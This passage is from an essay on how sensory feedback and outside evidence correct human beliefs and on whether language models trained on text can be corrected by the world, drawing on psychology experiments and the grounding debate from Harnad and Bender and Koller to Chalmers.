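Prism experiments are weaker evidence about belief than about movement. Most people who wear the goggles know that the view is wrong but still have to practise. Conversely, in Körding and Wolpert's first experiment, all ten participants spent hundreds of trials correcting for a displaced cursor, but when asked afterwards, none had noticed that it was out of place.

That result helps to answer an objection from the computational psychologist Elan Barenholtz, who argues in *LLMs show that perception doesn't reveal reality* that people do not see the world, even indirectly. A sheet of white paper indoors reflects less light than a lump of coal outdoors, but the paper looks white and the coal looks black. So the brain must construct what people see. The usual explanation is that the brain infers what the world is like and maintains an internal model of it. Barenholtz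 thinks the model is unnecessary. In his view, the brain exists to produce useful behaviour, and if the signals from the senses contain enough information to reconstruct the world, they contain enough to guide behaviour without a reconstruction. He quotes Brooks in support. On this view, how far away a door looks is a cue for how to move through it. Barenholtz compares the brain to a language model, which in his account stores no facts and produces each word from those before it.

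If this is right, perception does not show people how things are. It can still correct them, because a signal can do that without depicting anything, as long as it depends on the fault and someone responds to it. A blown fuse, for example, can alert someone to a faulty kettle without resembling it. Körding and Wolpert's participants responded to a displacement that they never noticed. Similarly, the appearance of the paper and the coal depends on their surfaces and not on the lighting, which is useful to someone who wants to write on the paper and burn the coal.

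The reply works less well for beliefs. Correcting a badly aimed reach is different from correcting a false belief, and if perception only supplies cues for movement, it is not obvious how it could bear on a claim about what a wall plug can hold. Part of the answer is that many beliefs imply something about what will happen when a person acts. Someone who believes a glass door is open and walks into it learns something, whether or not the experience depicted anything. But a person can't discover in this way that a belief about why a war started is false.

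### Taking the signals away

If the senses keep thinking on course, depriving people of sensory input should impair their thinking. In the early 1950s, psychologists working under Donald Hebb at McGill University tested this by paying male students $20 a day to lie on a bed in a small, lit room. The students wore goggles that let in light but no shapes, and gloves and cardboard cuffs that limited touch. A foam pillow and the hum of a fan masked most sounds. William Bexton, Woodburn Heron and Thomas Scott reported in 1954 that few students lasted more than two or three days. Many struggled to think in an orderly way, did worse on mental tests and saw things that were not there, including one who saw squirrels marching across a snowfield with sacks over their shoulders.

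The researchers also played the students recorded talks arguing that ghosts and telepathy are real. Students in isolation moved further towards belief than a comparison group, and some said later that they had become afraid of ghosts. This result comes closest to supporting the premise about correction, but the support is weak. The comparison group had full use of their senses and no better evidence about ghosts, so losing access to the facts can hardly explain why the isolated students changed their minds. They may have become more suggestible, or so bored that they welcomed any talk.

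Later experiments also cast doubt on how much of the effect came from the loss of sensation. In 1964, Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe left people for four hours in an ordinary room with a desk, a task to do and something to eat. Beforehand, half of them met a researcher in a white coat, gave a medical history, signed a release form and saw a tray of emergency drugs. Their room also had a "panic button". The researchers told the others that they were a comparison group. Those who expected trouble reported more strange experiences and did worse on several tests, although nobody had lost any sensation. The McGill students had also gone without conversation, movement and anything to do, which makes it hard to attribute the effect to the loss of sensation.

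People can hallucinate when they lose one sense, but the hallucinations don't always mislead them. In a 2004 study, Lotfi Merabet and colleagues blindfolded 13 healthy people for five days. Ten of them saw things, including faces and landscapes, and knew these were not real. They had plenty of other evidence, because they could talk, touch things and remember putting on the blindfold.

### Patients who deny that they are paralysed

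A stroke in the right half of the brain can paralyse the left side of the body, and some patients insist that they can still move it. Neurologists call this denial anosognosia. If a doctor asks such a patient to clap, they may wave the right hand and report that they have clapped. If the doctor points out that the left arm hasn't moved, they may say that it is tired or arthritic. Roland Vocat and colleagues followed 58 stroke patients for a study published in 2010. They found some degree of anosognosia in about a third of those they tested after three days, 18% after a week and 5% after six months.

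One explanation is that the brain doesn't receive the signal that would reveal the mistake. When people decide to move an arm, the brain predicts what the movement will feel like and compares this with the sensations that come back. If no sensations come back, or the comparison fails, the brain has no prediction error to act on, and the prediction alone gives the patient the impression of having moved.

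But other patients with an arm that is both numb and paralysed know that it doesn't work, because they can see it lying there and people tell them. Martin Davies, Anne Aimola Davies and Max Coltheart therefore argued in *Anosognosia and the Two-factor Theory of Delusions* (2005) that denial requires two separate faults. The missing feedback explains why the patient comes to think that the arm moves. A failure to evaluate beliefs, which they connect with further damage to the right side of the brain, explains why the patient keeps believing it despite the evidence.

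A 2013 experiment by Vocat and others supports the second part of this account. They gave patients word riddles with five clues, each more informative than the last. Patients with anosognosia were unusually confident in their early guesses and tended to keep them when later clues ruled them out. The riddles had nothing to do with paralysis, so the difficulty in revising beliefs seems to extend beyond beliefs about the arm.

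In 2009, Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues described a case that is harder to explain this way. A woman who denied her paralysis watched a video of herself, recognised at once that she could not move her left side, and did not deny it again. If her ability to evaluate beliefs had simply broken down, the video should have made no more difference than seeing her own arm did. Perhaps she gave it more weight because she saw herself from outside, at a moment when she was not trying to move. Some researchers prefer explanations without a second fault. Paul Fletcher and Chris Frith proposed in 2009 that, in schizophrenia, a single disturbance in how the brain handles prediction errors could produce both strange experiences and strange beliefs.

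The two accounts differ on whether evaluating a belief is a separate step from weighing a signal. On either account, these patients have lost one source of corrective feedback, and they don't revise their beliefs in response to the feedback they still receive. People with intact bodies would not have this problem, but the patients who know that their numb arm is paralysed can tell by sight alone.

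### What experience teaches experts

Long experience makes some professionals reliable and others merely confident. Two psychologists from opposing camps tried to explain the difference in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, while Gary Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, whose quick decisions are often excellent. They agreed on nearly everything of substance. They concluded that intuition is worth trusting if the environment contains reliable cues and the person has had the chance to learn them through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler describe a similar consensus in *Expertise in Decision Making*.

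Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both requirements. Some could tell that an infant had a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Interviewers asked them about particular cases and compiled a list of signs, including some that the medical literature had not yet recorded and a few that are the opposite of the signs in adults. An infection soon becomes obvious, so a nurse who guesses wrong finds out. Stock pickers have far less to learn from, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

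Feedback can also be fast, clear and misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for spotting patients about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease. The illnesses he observed were real, but they were not an independent test of his hunches, because his hunches determined whom he infected.

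Feedback can also fail to change how confident a person feels, as Kahneman found as a young officer in the Israeli army. He interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless. He accepted the statistics, which were independent of his opinion and bore directly on it, but he felt just as certain at the next interview.

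In fields like this, a simple formula often does better than an expert. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared clinicians' judgments with statistical rules. The rules were better in 63 studies and the clinicians in 8, with no difference in the other 65. The clinicians had met the patients, while the rules used only a few recorded facts. The rules did better largely because a rule always gives the same answer for the same facts, and people often don't.

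Political forecasting is harder still. Philip Tetlock collected some 82,000 predictions from 284 experts over about two decades, on questions such as whether a government would fall or a country's debt would grow, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts did little better than chance and worse than rules that simply extended recent trends. Kahneman and Klein emphasise that the experts also did no better at long-term forecasts than untrained people who read newspapers. They attribute the failure to the subject itself, because history on that scale depends on accidents that nobody can foresee.

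A forecaster would also struggle to learn from the results, because each outcome provides very little evidence about whether the forecaster's method is any good. Suppose an expert is right 55% of the time on questions where a coin would be right 50% of the time. That difference would reach two standard errors, the usual minimum for ruling out luck, after about 400 independent forecasts. A nurse might see that many infants in a year, but someone who makes ten-year predictions cannot wait for 400 of them to be settled.

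Tetlock found that the experts whose predictions failed changed their minds much less than they should have, given their own estimates. He had asked them in advance how likely different outcomes were if their view of a situation was right and if a rival view was right, and used their answers to calculate how far each outcome should change their minds. The experts who were wrong said they had almost been right, only the timing was off, or something unforeseeable had intervened. Any of these explanations may be true, as Quine would have pointed out, but experts whose predictions came true rarely mentioned that they had almost been wrong.

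Forecasters can improve if someone gives them precise questions and scores their answers. Between 2011 and 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a tournament in which most questions had a definite answer within a year and every forecast received a score. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team. About an hour of training in probability made people more accurate, and the best forecasters in one year generally stayed near the top in the next. None of them had to visit the countries they were forecasting about.

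### When a true conclusion hides a bad argument

Knowledge of the world can cause errors in logical reasoning. For example, if no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, then some cigarettes are not addictive, since the inexpensive ones can't be. But the premises don't imply that some addictive things are not cigarettes, because they allow for every addictive thing to be an expensive cigarette. Someone relying on what they know about the world could reject the first conclusion because it looks false, though it is valid, and accept the second because it is obviously true, though it doesn't follow.

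In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) gave students arguments like these, usually inside a short prose passage, and asked whether the conclusion followed. They told the students to assume that everything in the passage was true. The table shows the percentage who accepted each kind of conclusion.

| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
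|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (24 students) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| 2 (64 students) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| 3 (32 students) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not the conclusions followed from the premises. In the second, one group saw only the premises, without the surrounding prose, and showed the same bias. The instructions in the third stated twice that students should answer yes if, and only if, the conclusion followed from the passage, yet two thirds still accepted the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. *Debiasing by instruction* reports that an earlier study found some benefit from stronger instructions about logical necessity, but its own first experiment found none.

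The validity of an argument affected students' judgments more when its conclusion looked false. Evans and colleagues suggest that people may accept a conclusion they agree with and only examine the argument for one they don't, which would fit Peirce's view that surprise prompts inquiry. Another explanation they offer is that students may have seen no harm in accepting an invalid conclusion they knew to be true, because it didn't contradict the premises.

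Either way, more contact with the facts would not have helped. Anyone who investigated would quickly find addictive things that are not cigarettes and become more confident in the conclusion, but this would not show whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Going over the premises again would have exposed the mistake, and whether students did that seems to have depended on what they already believed.

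People often skip such a review even when it is easy. Kahneman and Klein describe a problem in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents. Adding the prices shows that this is wrong, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. About half of the students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard answered incorrectly, as did about 90% at somewhat less selective universities.

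### The flood that did not come

The best-known account of people who keep a belief after the facts refute it is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, believed extraterrestrials had told her that a great flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group by pretending to believe. Neither the saucers nor the flood arrived. According to the book, Martin then received a message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. The committed members accepted this, and the group, which had shown little interest in converts, began to look for them. Festinger used the case to support his theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that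 people find conflicting beliefs uncomfortable and relieve the discomfort by adjusting their beliefs or seeking support for them.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared the book with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and magazines of the period, and concluded that the book's main claims are false and that the psychologists knew it. The group had been recruiting for months before the predicted flood. Martin's follower Charles Laughead had sent announcements to more than fifty editors and publishers, and the researchers' own notes describe members trying hard to convert five visiting teenagers. When the flood didn't come, the group broke up, and an observer who visited on Christmas Day found no sign of recruitment. In 1955 Martin told a flying saucer magazine that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, and the 24 volumes of her teachings compiled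 by later followers do not defend the prediction.

The papers also show that the researchers had given the group some of its evidence. One observer introduced herself with an invented dream about a shining man who saved her from a flood, and Martin took it as independent confirmation. Members revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night itself, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation, then went outside and asked Laughead to help him with his doubts. Martin wrote the message about the light only after Riecken had come back and announced that his doubts were gone. Her followers were therefore relying on evidence that seemed to come from outside the group but that the researchers had shaped to fit its beliefs.

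Studies of other groups give mixed support to the original story. Melton, in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (1985), reviewed several failed prophecies and argued that such failures tend to strengthen religious groups. Kelly replies that two of the five groups Melton counted as survivors broke up immediately and another lost many of its members. He adds that groups that collapse leave few traces, so a review of known cases will contain too many survivors.

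Kelly's evidence shows that the flood's failure to arrive did correct people, though perhaps less than he suggests. He accepts that members held on to their belief for up to several days. He describes Laughead's suggestion that perhaps their spirits had been lifted as a retreat from the prophecy, but it could equally have been a way of saving it. Martin and the Laugheads also went on believing in messages from space. A flood predicted for a specific date is about as good an outside check as there is. Its absence refuted the prediction, but Martin could keep trusting the source by giving up a smaller belief.

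Melton's article opens with a message from "Mrs. Keech", the name that *When Prophecy Fails* gave to Martin. The message, dated 1985, warns of winds, fires and raging floods but doesn't say when they will come. According to Kelly, Martin had told an Arizona newspaper within two years of the failed prophecy that nobody could know the hour of a cataclysm. With her beliefs revised in this way, a day that passed without a cataclysm could no longer prove her wrong.

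## The argument that models trained on text are cut off from the world, and the replies

The third premise of the argument about AI is that a model trained on text cannot observe the world. Even people who resist correction usually can. On the night of the failed prophecy, Dorothy Martin's followers could look out of the window and see that there was no flood. Most of the writing behind this premise is about meaning, specifically whether such a model's words refer to anything. Correction comes up less often, but to argue about meaning, both sides had to spell out what a model trained on text is missing.

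### Dreyfus, Harnad and the Chinese dictionary

This argument is older than language models. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus attacked the assumption that intelligence consists of applying rules to stored facts. People have to interpret a rule before they can apply it, and if they need a second rule for that, they have to interpret the second one too. Dreyfus thought the regress stops because people ultimately rely on skill. Someone learning to drive or dance follows instructions slowly and awkwardly until their body can do the task without them. He thought even perception is partly a skill, since people have to move a hand across silk in the right way to feel how smooth it is. A computer has no body, so in his view it could not acquire these skills.

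Dreyfus was writing about programs whose rules people had written by hand. The regress of rules is not an objection to neural networks, which learn from examples. Chalmers suggests that a huge amount of text may even give a language model much of the background Dreyfus had in mind, since engineers can adapt such models to control bodies with fairly brief further training.

Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), also had rule-following programs in mind. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese, so that each definition leads only to more words to look up. This would be very hard for someone who already speaks another language, though people who decipher ancient scripts do something similar by drawing on their own language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thought it would be impossible to learn a first language this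 way, and that a program that only manipulates symbols was in the same position.

His solution was to connect some of the symbols to the senses. A system would first form copies of the patterns that objects cast on its sensors, which would let it tell one horse from another. It would then learn which features distinguish horses from mules, donkeys and anything else it might confuse with them, and attach the name "horse" to whatever has those features. Once it had learned some names this way, it could learn others from sentences. For example, a system that can recognise horses and stripes could be told that a zebra is a striped horse, and should then recognise the first zebra it sees.

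Harnad therefore didn't object to learning from text as such. He thought it worked well for a learner who had some other starting point.

### The octopus and the bear

The best-known version of the argument about language models is in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. In its thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages over an underwater telegraph cable. A brilliant octopus, which knows no English and has never seen the islands, taps the cable. It listens until it can predict how the second castaway will answer the first, then cuts the cable and answers in the second castaway's place.

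The octopus handles small talk well. The first castaway then invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks how it worked. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, but it sends congratulations because the second castaway often responded to such messages that way, and nobody notices the deception. Then a bear attacks the first castaway, who grabs some sticks and asks for help making a weapon, which the octopus can't give. Bender and Koller remark that the castaway would now see through the deception, given enough time during the attack.

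"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) concludes that a system which learns only from the form of language cannot learn meaning, which it defines as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate. In the paper's test of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the prompt was a plea for help from someone being chased by a bear and carrying only sticks, and the model's replies were useless.

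Later models handle such requests much better. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, observed that language models often give plausible answers to questions like how to build a coconut catapult. They therefore retold the story so that the castaways might never notice the switch. The original argument relied on the octopus's behavior eventually revealing its ignorance. Without that, the argument rests only on the intuition that the octopus's messages mean nothing, which a bear attack could not test.

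The octopus had trouble partly because it had listened to only two people. A language model learns from the writing of millions, including people who have encountered bears. Bender and Koller could answer that there will always be some new object that nobody has written about. But the castaway would have the same problem with an unfamiliar animal, and would deal with it by drawing on what is already known about other animals.

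Their paper also contains a less famous example, in which a model learns from all the Java code on GitHub but never receives a program's inputs and outputs. Someone then asks it to run a program. Bender and Koller thought this test would be unfair, because nothing in the training data shows what running a program does. They deliberately left out the inputs and outputs, so the argument doesn't cover a model that can run its code and read the result.

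### What text leaves out

*Experience Grounds Language* (2020), by Yonatan Bisk and colleagues, treats contact with the world as a matter of degree. It describes five levels of experience from which a system might learn language. The first is a curated collection of text, and the second is the text of the whole internet. The third adds images and sound, the fourth adds action, and the fifth adds interaction with other people. The paper says that nobody can learn language from the radio, from television or alone.

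To show what each level contributes, they asked whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. Someone who read the internet might learn that oranges and baseballs both roll. Someone who watched videos would also know that the orange is softer, but might not know how hard to grip it. Someone who had handled all three would understand that an orange can be held and thrown like a baseball, and peeled and eaten like a banana.

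Each level adds some knowledge of oranges, but the ability to correct mistakes increases most between the third level and the fourth, where someone who thinks an orange will bounce can test that by dropping one. Adding pictures to a model's training data gives it more to learn from, but no more ability to test what it has learned.

Jacob Browning, a philosopher, and Yann LeCun made a similar case in *AI and the Limits of Language* (2022), in the magazine Noema. They argued that words carry rather little information, and that conversation works because people already share an unspoken understanding of the world. A language model has only the words, so its knowledge "begins and ends with more words". Their argument is mainly that the model's knowledge is shallow, but someone with shallow knowledge can still be open to correction.

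In *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines* (2023), Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy listed what people can do because they know what words mean. People can describe what is in front of them, choose words to suit their goals, follow instructions, understand new combinations of words, and change their beliefs when somebody tells them something. Lake and Murphy thought that models fell short because the meanings of their words came from text patterns alone, with too little connection to perception, action and goals. The last ability is directly relevant to correction, because a person who hears that a shop has moved will go to the new address.

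In *Turing's Mistake* (2026), the computer scientist Peter Denning returned to Dreyfus's theme. He argues that a computer can only work on what someone has encoded, and that tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words, is hard to encode. A great violinist, for example, can't tell a pupil how to produce the same sound. The publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, lists five areas of tacit knowledge: common sense, everyday dealings with people and surroundings, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and culture. Denning's main evidence is Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to write common sense down as a database. After forty years it held 25 million entries, and Denning says that even these could not make a computer program an expert.

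Cyc is good evidence that people cannot write down everything they know as statements, but poor evidence about systems that learn from examples, because a neural network can pick up a pattern that nobody has stated. Denning himself expects networks to develop tacit knowledge that people can't read, so he concedes that machines can hold knowledge nobody has articulated. His argument about how skills improve is stronger. A violinist who plays a sour note hears it and moves a finger, but a model that reads descriptions of violin playing gets no such feedback from them, however good they are.

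### Chalmers's thinker without senses

In March 2023, New York University held a public debate, *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* LeCun, Lake and Browning argued that they do, against the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick, the psychologist Gary Lupyan and David Chalmers.

Chalmers reduces the case against language models to a short argument: they have no senses, and genuine thought requires senses, so they have no genuine thoughts. He mainly attacks the second premise, which he calls the sense-thought thesis and states as "Thinking requires having had the capacity to sense." This wording allows for someone who loses their senses and continues to think with the concepts they already have.

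He makes the thesis as easy to defend as he can by defining sensing broadly. It includes anything that brings in information from outside, involves sensory experience, or represents things in the way a picture does. It also includes sensing one's own body, but not observing one's own thoughts. However, the thesis has to hold for every possible thinker, because AI systems aren't human. Aristotle and Aquinas accepted it for human beings but not for angels.

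Chalmers borrows his first example from the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna. A man comes into existence fully formed, floating in the air. Something covers his eyes, he feels no breeze, and his limbs are spread so that they don't touch each other. Avicenna held that this man would affirm his own existence without affirming that he had a body. Chalmers says the floating man doesn't quite refute the thesis, because his eyes work and he could perhaps feel his body from the inside. A better example would be a "pure thinker", which has never had any senses or even mental images. No known human fits this description. Helen Keller, whom people sometimes mention, could touch, taste and smell, and was not born deaf or blind. Chalmers thinks a human born without any senses would probably never learn to think.

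Chalmers asks readers to imagine an AI system that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and eventually proves that there are infinitely many primes. Such a system seems conceivable, and Chalmers holds that what seems conceivable is possible unless there is some reason to think otherwise. One such reason would be a discovery that all human thinking involves some hidden process that requires senses. One could then say that the system was doing something that merely resembles thinking. Chalmers replies that he knows of no good candidate for such a process, and that even if there were one, the system would be on a par with a thinker in most ways that matter.

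Other candidates come from theories that say thought depends on something beyond the thinker's abstract reasoning. Each theory has a weak form about some thoughts and a strong form about all thoughts, and only the strong form would rule out a pure thinker.

| What thought may depend on | A case where it plausibly does | Chalmers's reply to the claim that it always does |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory experience | The concept of red | The concept of two does not seem to be sensory, and even if it is in humans, it need not be in machines |
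| The thinker's environment | Thoughts about water, which require some connection to water | A being with no senses could still think that two plus two is four |
| Tools | Remembering with the help of a notebook | The usual argument compares the notebook with memory inside the head, so it assumes that some thinking happens there |
| The body and its movements | Knowing how to dance | Arithmetic may require mental action, but hardly bodily action |

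He admits that none of this is conclusive. People can seem to conceive of impossible things, such as a largest prime number before they have seen the proof that there isn't one. The argument shows at most that a lack of senses is not enough to prove that a model doesn't think, and it doesn't show that any existing model does.

Chalmers also concedes that a pure thinker would miss a good deal. It could not fully grasp redness, pain or loudness, or know how to ride a bicycle. It might understand space only as mathematics. It could describe "the stuff with such-and-such properties", but could not have the ordinary concept of water, or think about Barack Obama as people who have heard of him can. It could also never think "this" or "that" about an object in front of it. Its ideas about the outside world would be hypotheses about structure, for example that certain quantities exist and obey certain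 laws. If it could observe its own thoughts, it might work out a small science of what causes them, but otherwise it could only speculate.

A closer comparison for a language model is what Chalmers calls a pure thinker/talker, which can receive and produce language but has no other senses. He argues that such a being could notice patterns in its messages and infer what sort of world produces them. Suppose it receives one message a day with the time of a morning high tide: 6:10, then 7:00, then 7:50. It could infer that whatever causes the tide returns about every 24 hours and 50 minutes, which is true of the moon, and predict 8:40 for the next day. If the next message gives 6:10 again, the thinker could learn from text alone that something it believed was false. It would have trouble finding the mistake, as a carpenter does when a shelf falls, because the mistake could concern the tide, the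 harbour or the person sending the times.

The example depends on new messages continuing to arrive. A thinker with a finished archive could set aside the last page unread, predict what it says and then check, but it could not get a report of tomorrow's tide.

In his slides for the debate *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023), Chalmers distinguishes behaving as if one understands from having the experience of understanding. He suggests that current models may behave this way without having the experience, and that past a certain point, whether they really understand is a question about what the word means. The behaviour is what matters for whether their reasoning gets corrected.

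### Borrowed reference and borrowed grounding

Several philosophers hold that models could refer to things by relying on people who have encountered those things, an idea that comes from earlier work on human speakers. Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet he meant elms when he said "elm", because other speakers could tell the difference and he used the word as they did. Chalmers thinks a pure thinker/talker could come to think about Obama in the same way, through sentences whose history leads back to him.

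Tyler Burge's *Individualism and the Mental* (1979) describes a man with arthritis in several joints who comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis affects only the joints, and he gives up the belief. Burge argued that the man was thinking about arthritis all along, because he used the word as a member of a community whose experts know what it covers. His belief was therefore false, and the doctor could correct it. Reading what the doctor said in a medical book would have corrected him equally well. But finding out what causes the pain in his thigh requires somebody to examine him.

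*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* rejects the idea of borrowed reference. It argues that words have many possible interpretations, that only a speaker's intentions determine which one is right, and that language models have no such intentions. Even if that is true, their outputs can mislead people. A station computer has no intentions either, but passengers can miss their train if it prints the wrong departure time.

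Coelho Mollo and Millière set out to say exactly what a model's internal states would need in order to be about the world. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding:

- *Referential* grounding connects a representation to the thing it stands for.
- *Sensorimotor* grounding connects a word to sights, sounds and movements stored in the same system.
- *Relational* grounding connects a word to other words.
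- *Communicative* grounding is the work that two speakers do to make sure they understand each other.
- *Epistemic* grounding connects language to a store of facts, such as a medical database.

They argue that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question. They think his solution falls short because it ties words to sensory representations without explaining how those representations come to be about anything.

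The final version, published in February 2026, sets two conditions for reference. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and training or evolution must have favoured the state because it carries that information. Coelho Mollo and Millière explain on the Brains Blog how a language model could satisfy both. Text carries information about the world because people who live in the world wrote it. And when developers train a model to give accurate answers, training favours the states that help it get the facts right. Coelho Mollo and Millière think training on prediction alone may sometimes be enough. For example, networks trained only to predict moves in a board game learned to track the pieces.

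On this account, a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a language model's words to refer to the world. Attaching the model to a robot that carries out its commands adds nothing to what its words refer to if the success or failure of the robot's movements never shaped the model. Newer robot models are different, on this view, because their training connects what they sense and do with whether the action succeeds.

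In a comment below the post, Wojciech Kryszak objects that people also tune simple industrial controllers until they behave successfully, and that in both cases a human judges the success. This objection is debatable as a point about meaning, but it reveals a real weakness in the argument from accuracy when the question is correction, because if a person rates a model's answers, training favours whatever the rater believes to be accurate.

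Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects more broadly that Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions for reference are themselves a description in words, and that language can only ever produce more concepts about grounding. This seems to ask too much of a theory, since a description of digestion can be correct without digesting anything.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, take the opposite side from Coelho Mollo and Millière. They argue that models get around the grounding problem without solving it, by using content that people have already connected to the world. They express this in mathematical terms. Let *h* be a person's situation, including what they know and want to find out. P_human(*h*) is the set of claims that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable written sources in that situation, and P_AI(*h*)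 is the set that the person would draw from the model's answer. The answer is sound if

P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*)

In words, the answer must contain nothing that the sources don't support. A claim that goes beyond them is a hallucination.

The formula gets stricter if people in different situations might type the same question. Suppose one person with a brick wall and another with a plasterboard wall both ask whether a plug will hold forty kilograms, and neither mentions the type of wall. The model is safe only if it keeps to claims in both people's sets, such as the claim that the answer depends on the wall.

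Floridi and colleagues accept that, under their definition, a hallucination can happen to be true, and a falsehood is not a hallucination if the sources contain it. A model could therefore be perfectly sound and still repeat every mistake in its sources. Their diagram has an arrow for experience that runs directly from people to the world, but no such arrow from the model. They conclude that models lack "unmediated access" to the world. But most human knowledge is mediated too. Nobody has unmediated access to an electron, yet physicists use instruments to correct their beliefs about electrons. Direct access matters less for correction than whether evidence from the world can contradict what the model says. Floridi and colleagues seem to allow for this in practice, since they recommend tools and verification to make models more reliable.

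Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, come closest to addressing the question of correction. They define intelligence as motivation, prediction, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience. They argue that prediction doesn't require grounding, as language models have shown, but the other three do. To tell better from worse, or discover what its actions cause, a system needs feedback from something outside its own symbols, though that feedback need not be physical.

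Their example is an agent on the internet that has no body beyond the computers it runs on and has to earn a certain amount of money. It offers code fixes and small programs for sale, compares what each brings in, and does more of what works. A human partner transfers the money and gets past bot detection, but contributes no ideas. Buyers' decisions don't depend on how good the agent thinks its work is, so each sale or failure to sell is an outside check on its judgment.

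Ma and Narayanan concede that a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition, and that AI will probably reach intelligence first in embodied systems. Their conclusion also depends on their definition of intelligence. They overstate the need for interaction when they treat it as the critical component in learning about causes. Someone who reads the report of a randomised trial can learn that a drug lowers blood pressure without giving it to anybody, although the researchers who ran the trial had to intervene.

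### Other people's corrections

Text can carry the results of corrections as well as observations. In 1913, Robert Millikan published a value for the charge of the electron that was about 0.6% too low, largely because he had used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Physicists relied on his value until X-ray measurements around 1930 gave a higher one and led them to recheck the viscosity. A language model trained today can give the right charge without measuring anything. But the physics literature available in 1925 largely agreed on the wrong value. A model trained on all of it might have detected small discrepancies, but rereading could not have replaced the X-ray measurements.

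People record corrections unevenly. Air accident investigators publish hundreds of pages on why a plane crashed, but a carpenter who finds that a wall plug is loose, moves it five centimetres and tries again writes nothing down. In crafts, sport and most everyday work, people make many of their corrections without putting them into words, so a reader can learn what the finished shelf looks like and how to put one up, but reads about few of the failures. Dreyfus and Denning are more convincing on this point than in their claims about what machines can never know.

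Text also doesn't respond to the reader. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that written words seem intelligent, but give the same answer forever when questioned. A language model gives new answers to new questions, but its training text stays the same. If a model recommends a wall plug for a shelf and the shelf falls, nothing in that text changes. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, similarly complains that such models have no ground truth.

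Several of the arguments about meaning are much weaker when applied to how mistakes get corrected. A model can learn that a traffic report was wrong without knowing what red looks like, and a test can show that its program crashes whether or not the model has intentions. The limit on "this" and "that", which Chalmers mentions only briefly, matters more here. A model can get general claims about plugs and plaster from books, but to be right about whether this wall is damp, it needs a report from someone or something that has been in contact with the wall. Bisk's distinction between watching and acting still applies, as does Ma and Narayanan's case for feedback, provided that acting can include sending a message and reading the reply.

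The octopus illustrates both positions. While it only listens, its beliefs about coconuts have no effect on the messages it receives. It can learn that it predicted the next message wrongly, but not whether a catapult with a shorter arm would work. Once it has cut the cable and started to answer, it can suggest the shorter arm, and the castaway may build the catapult and report that it failed. The octopus still can't handle anything on the island and has never seen a coconut, but it now has a way to learn that its advice was bad. It would have no such way in the case of the bear, because a castaway who followed bad advice about the bear might be killed before sending another message.

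## What text alone teaches a model about the physical world

The octopus on the telegraph cable has never seen a coconut, but it could learn from enough overheard messages that coconuts are brown, hard and full of liquid. Experiments can measure how much a learner picks up from text alone. This matters for correction because a reasoner that already knows how things look and behave makes fewer mistakes about them, and can catch some of its remaining mistakes by noticing that a result is implausible.

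### Colours and compass points

Language models seem to learn something from text about which colours look alike, even though colour seems especially hard to learn that way. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested three models trained only on text. They used the names that 51 people had given to 330 colour samples, and each sample's position in a three-dimensional space where colours that look more different are further apart. A model represents a word as a long list of numbers, and the researchers looked for a simple formula that would turn the numbers for a colour's names into its position. They tested the formulas on samples left out of the fitting, using a scale on which 1 is perfect prediction. The best formulas scored about 0.75 higher than formulas fitted to shuffled positions.

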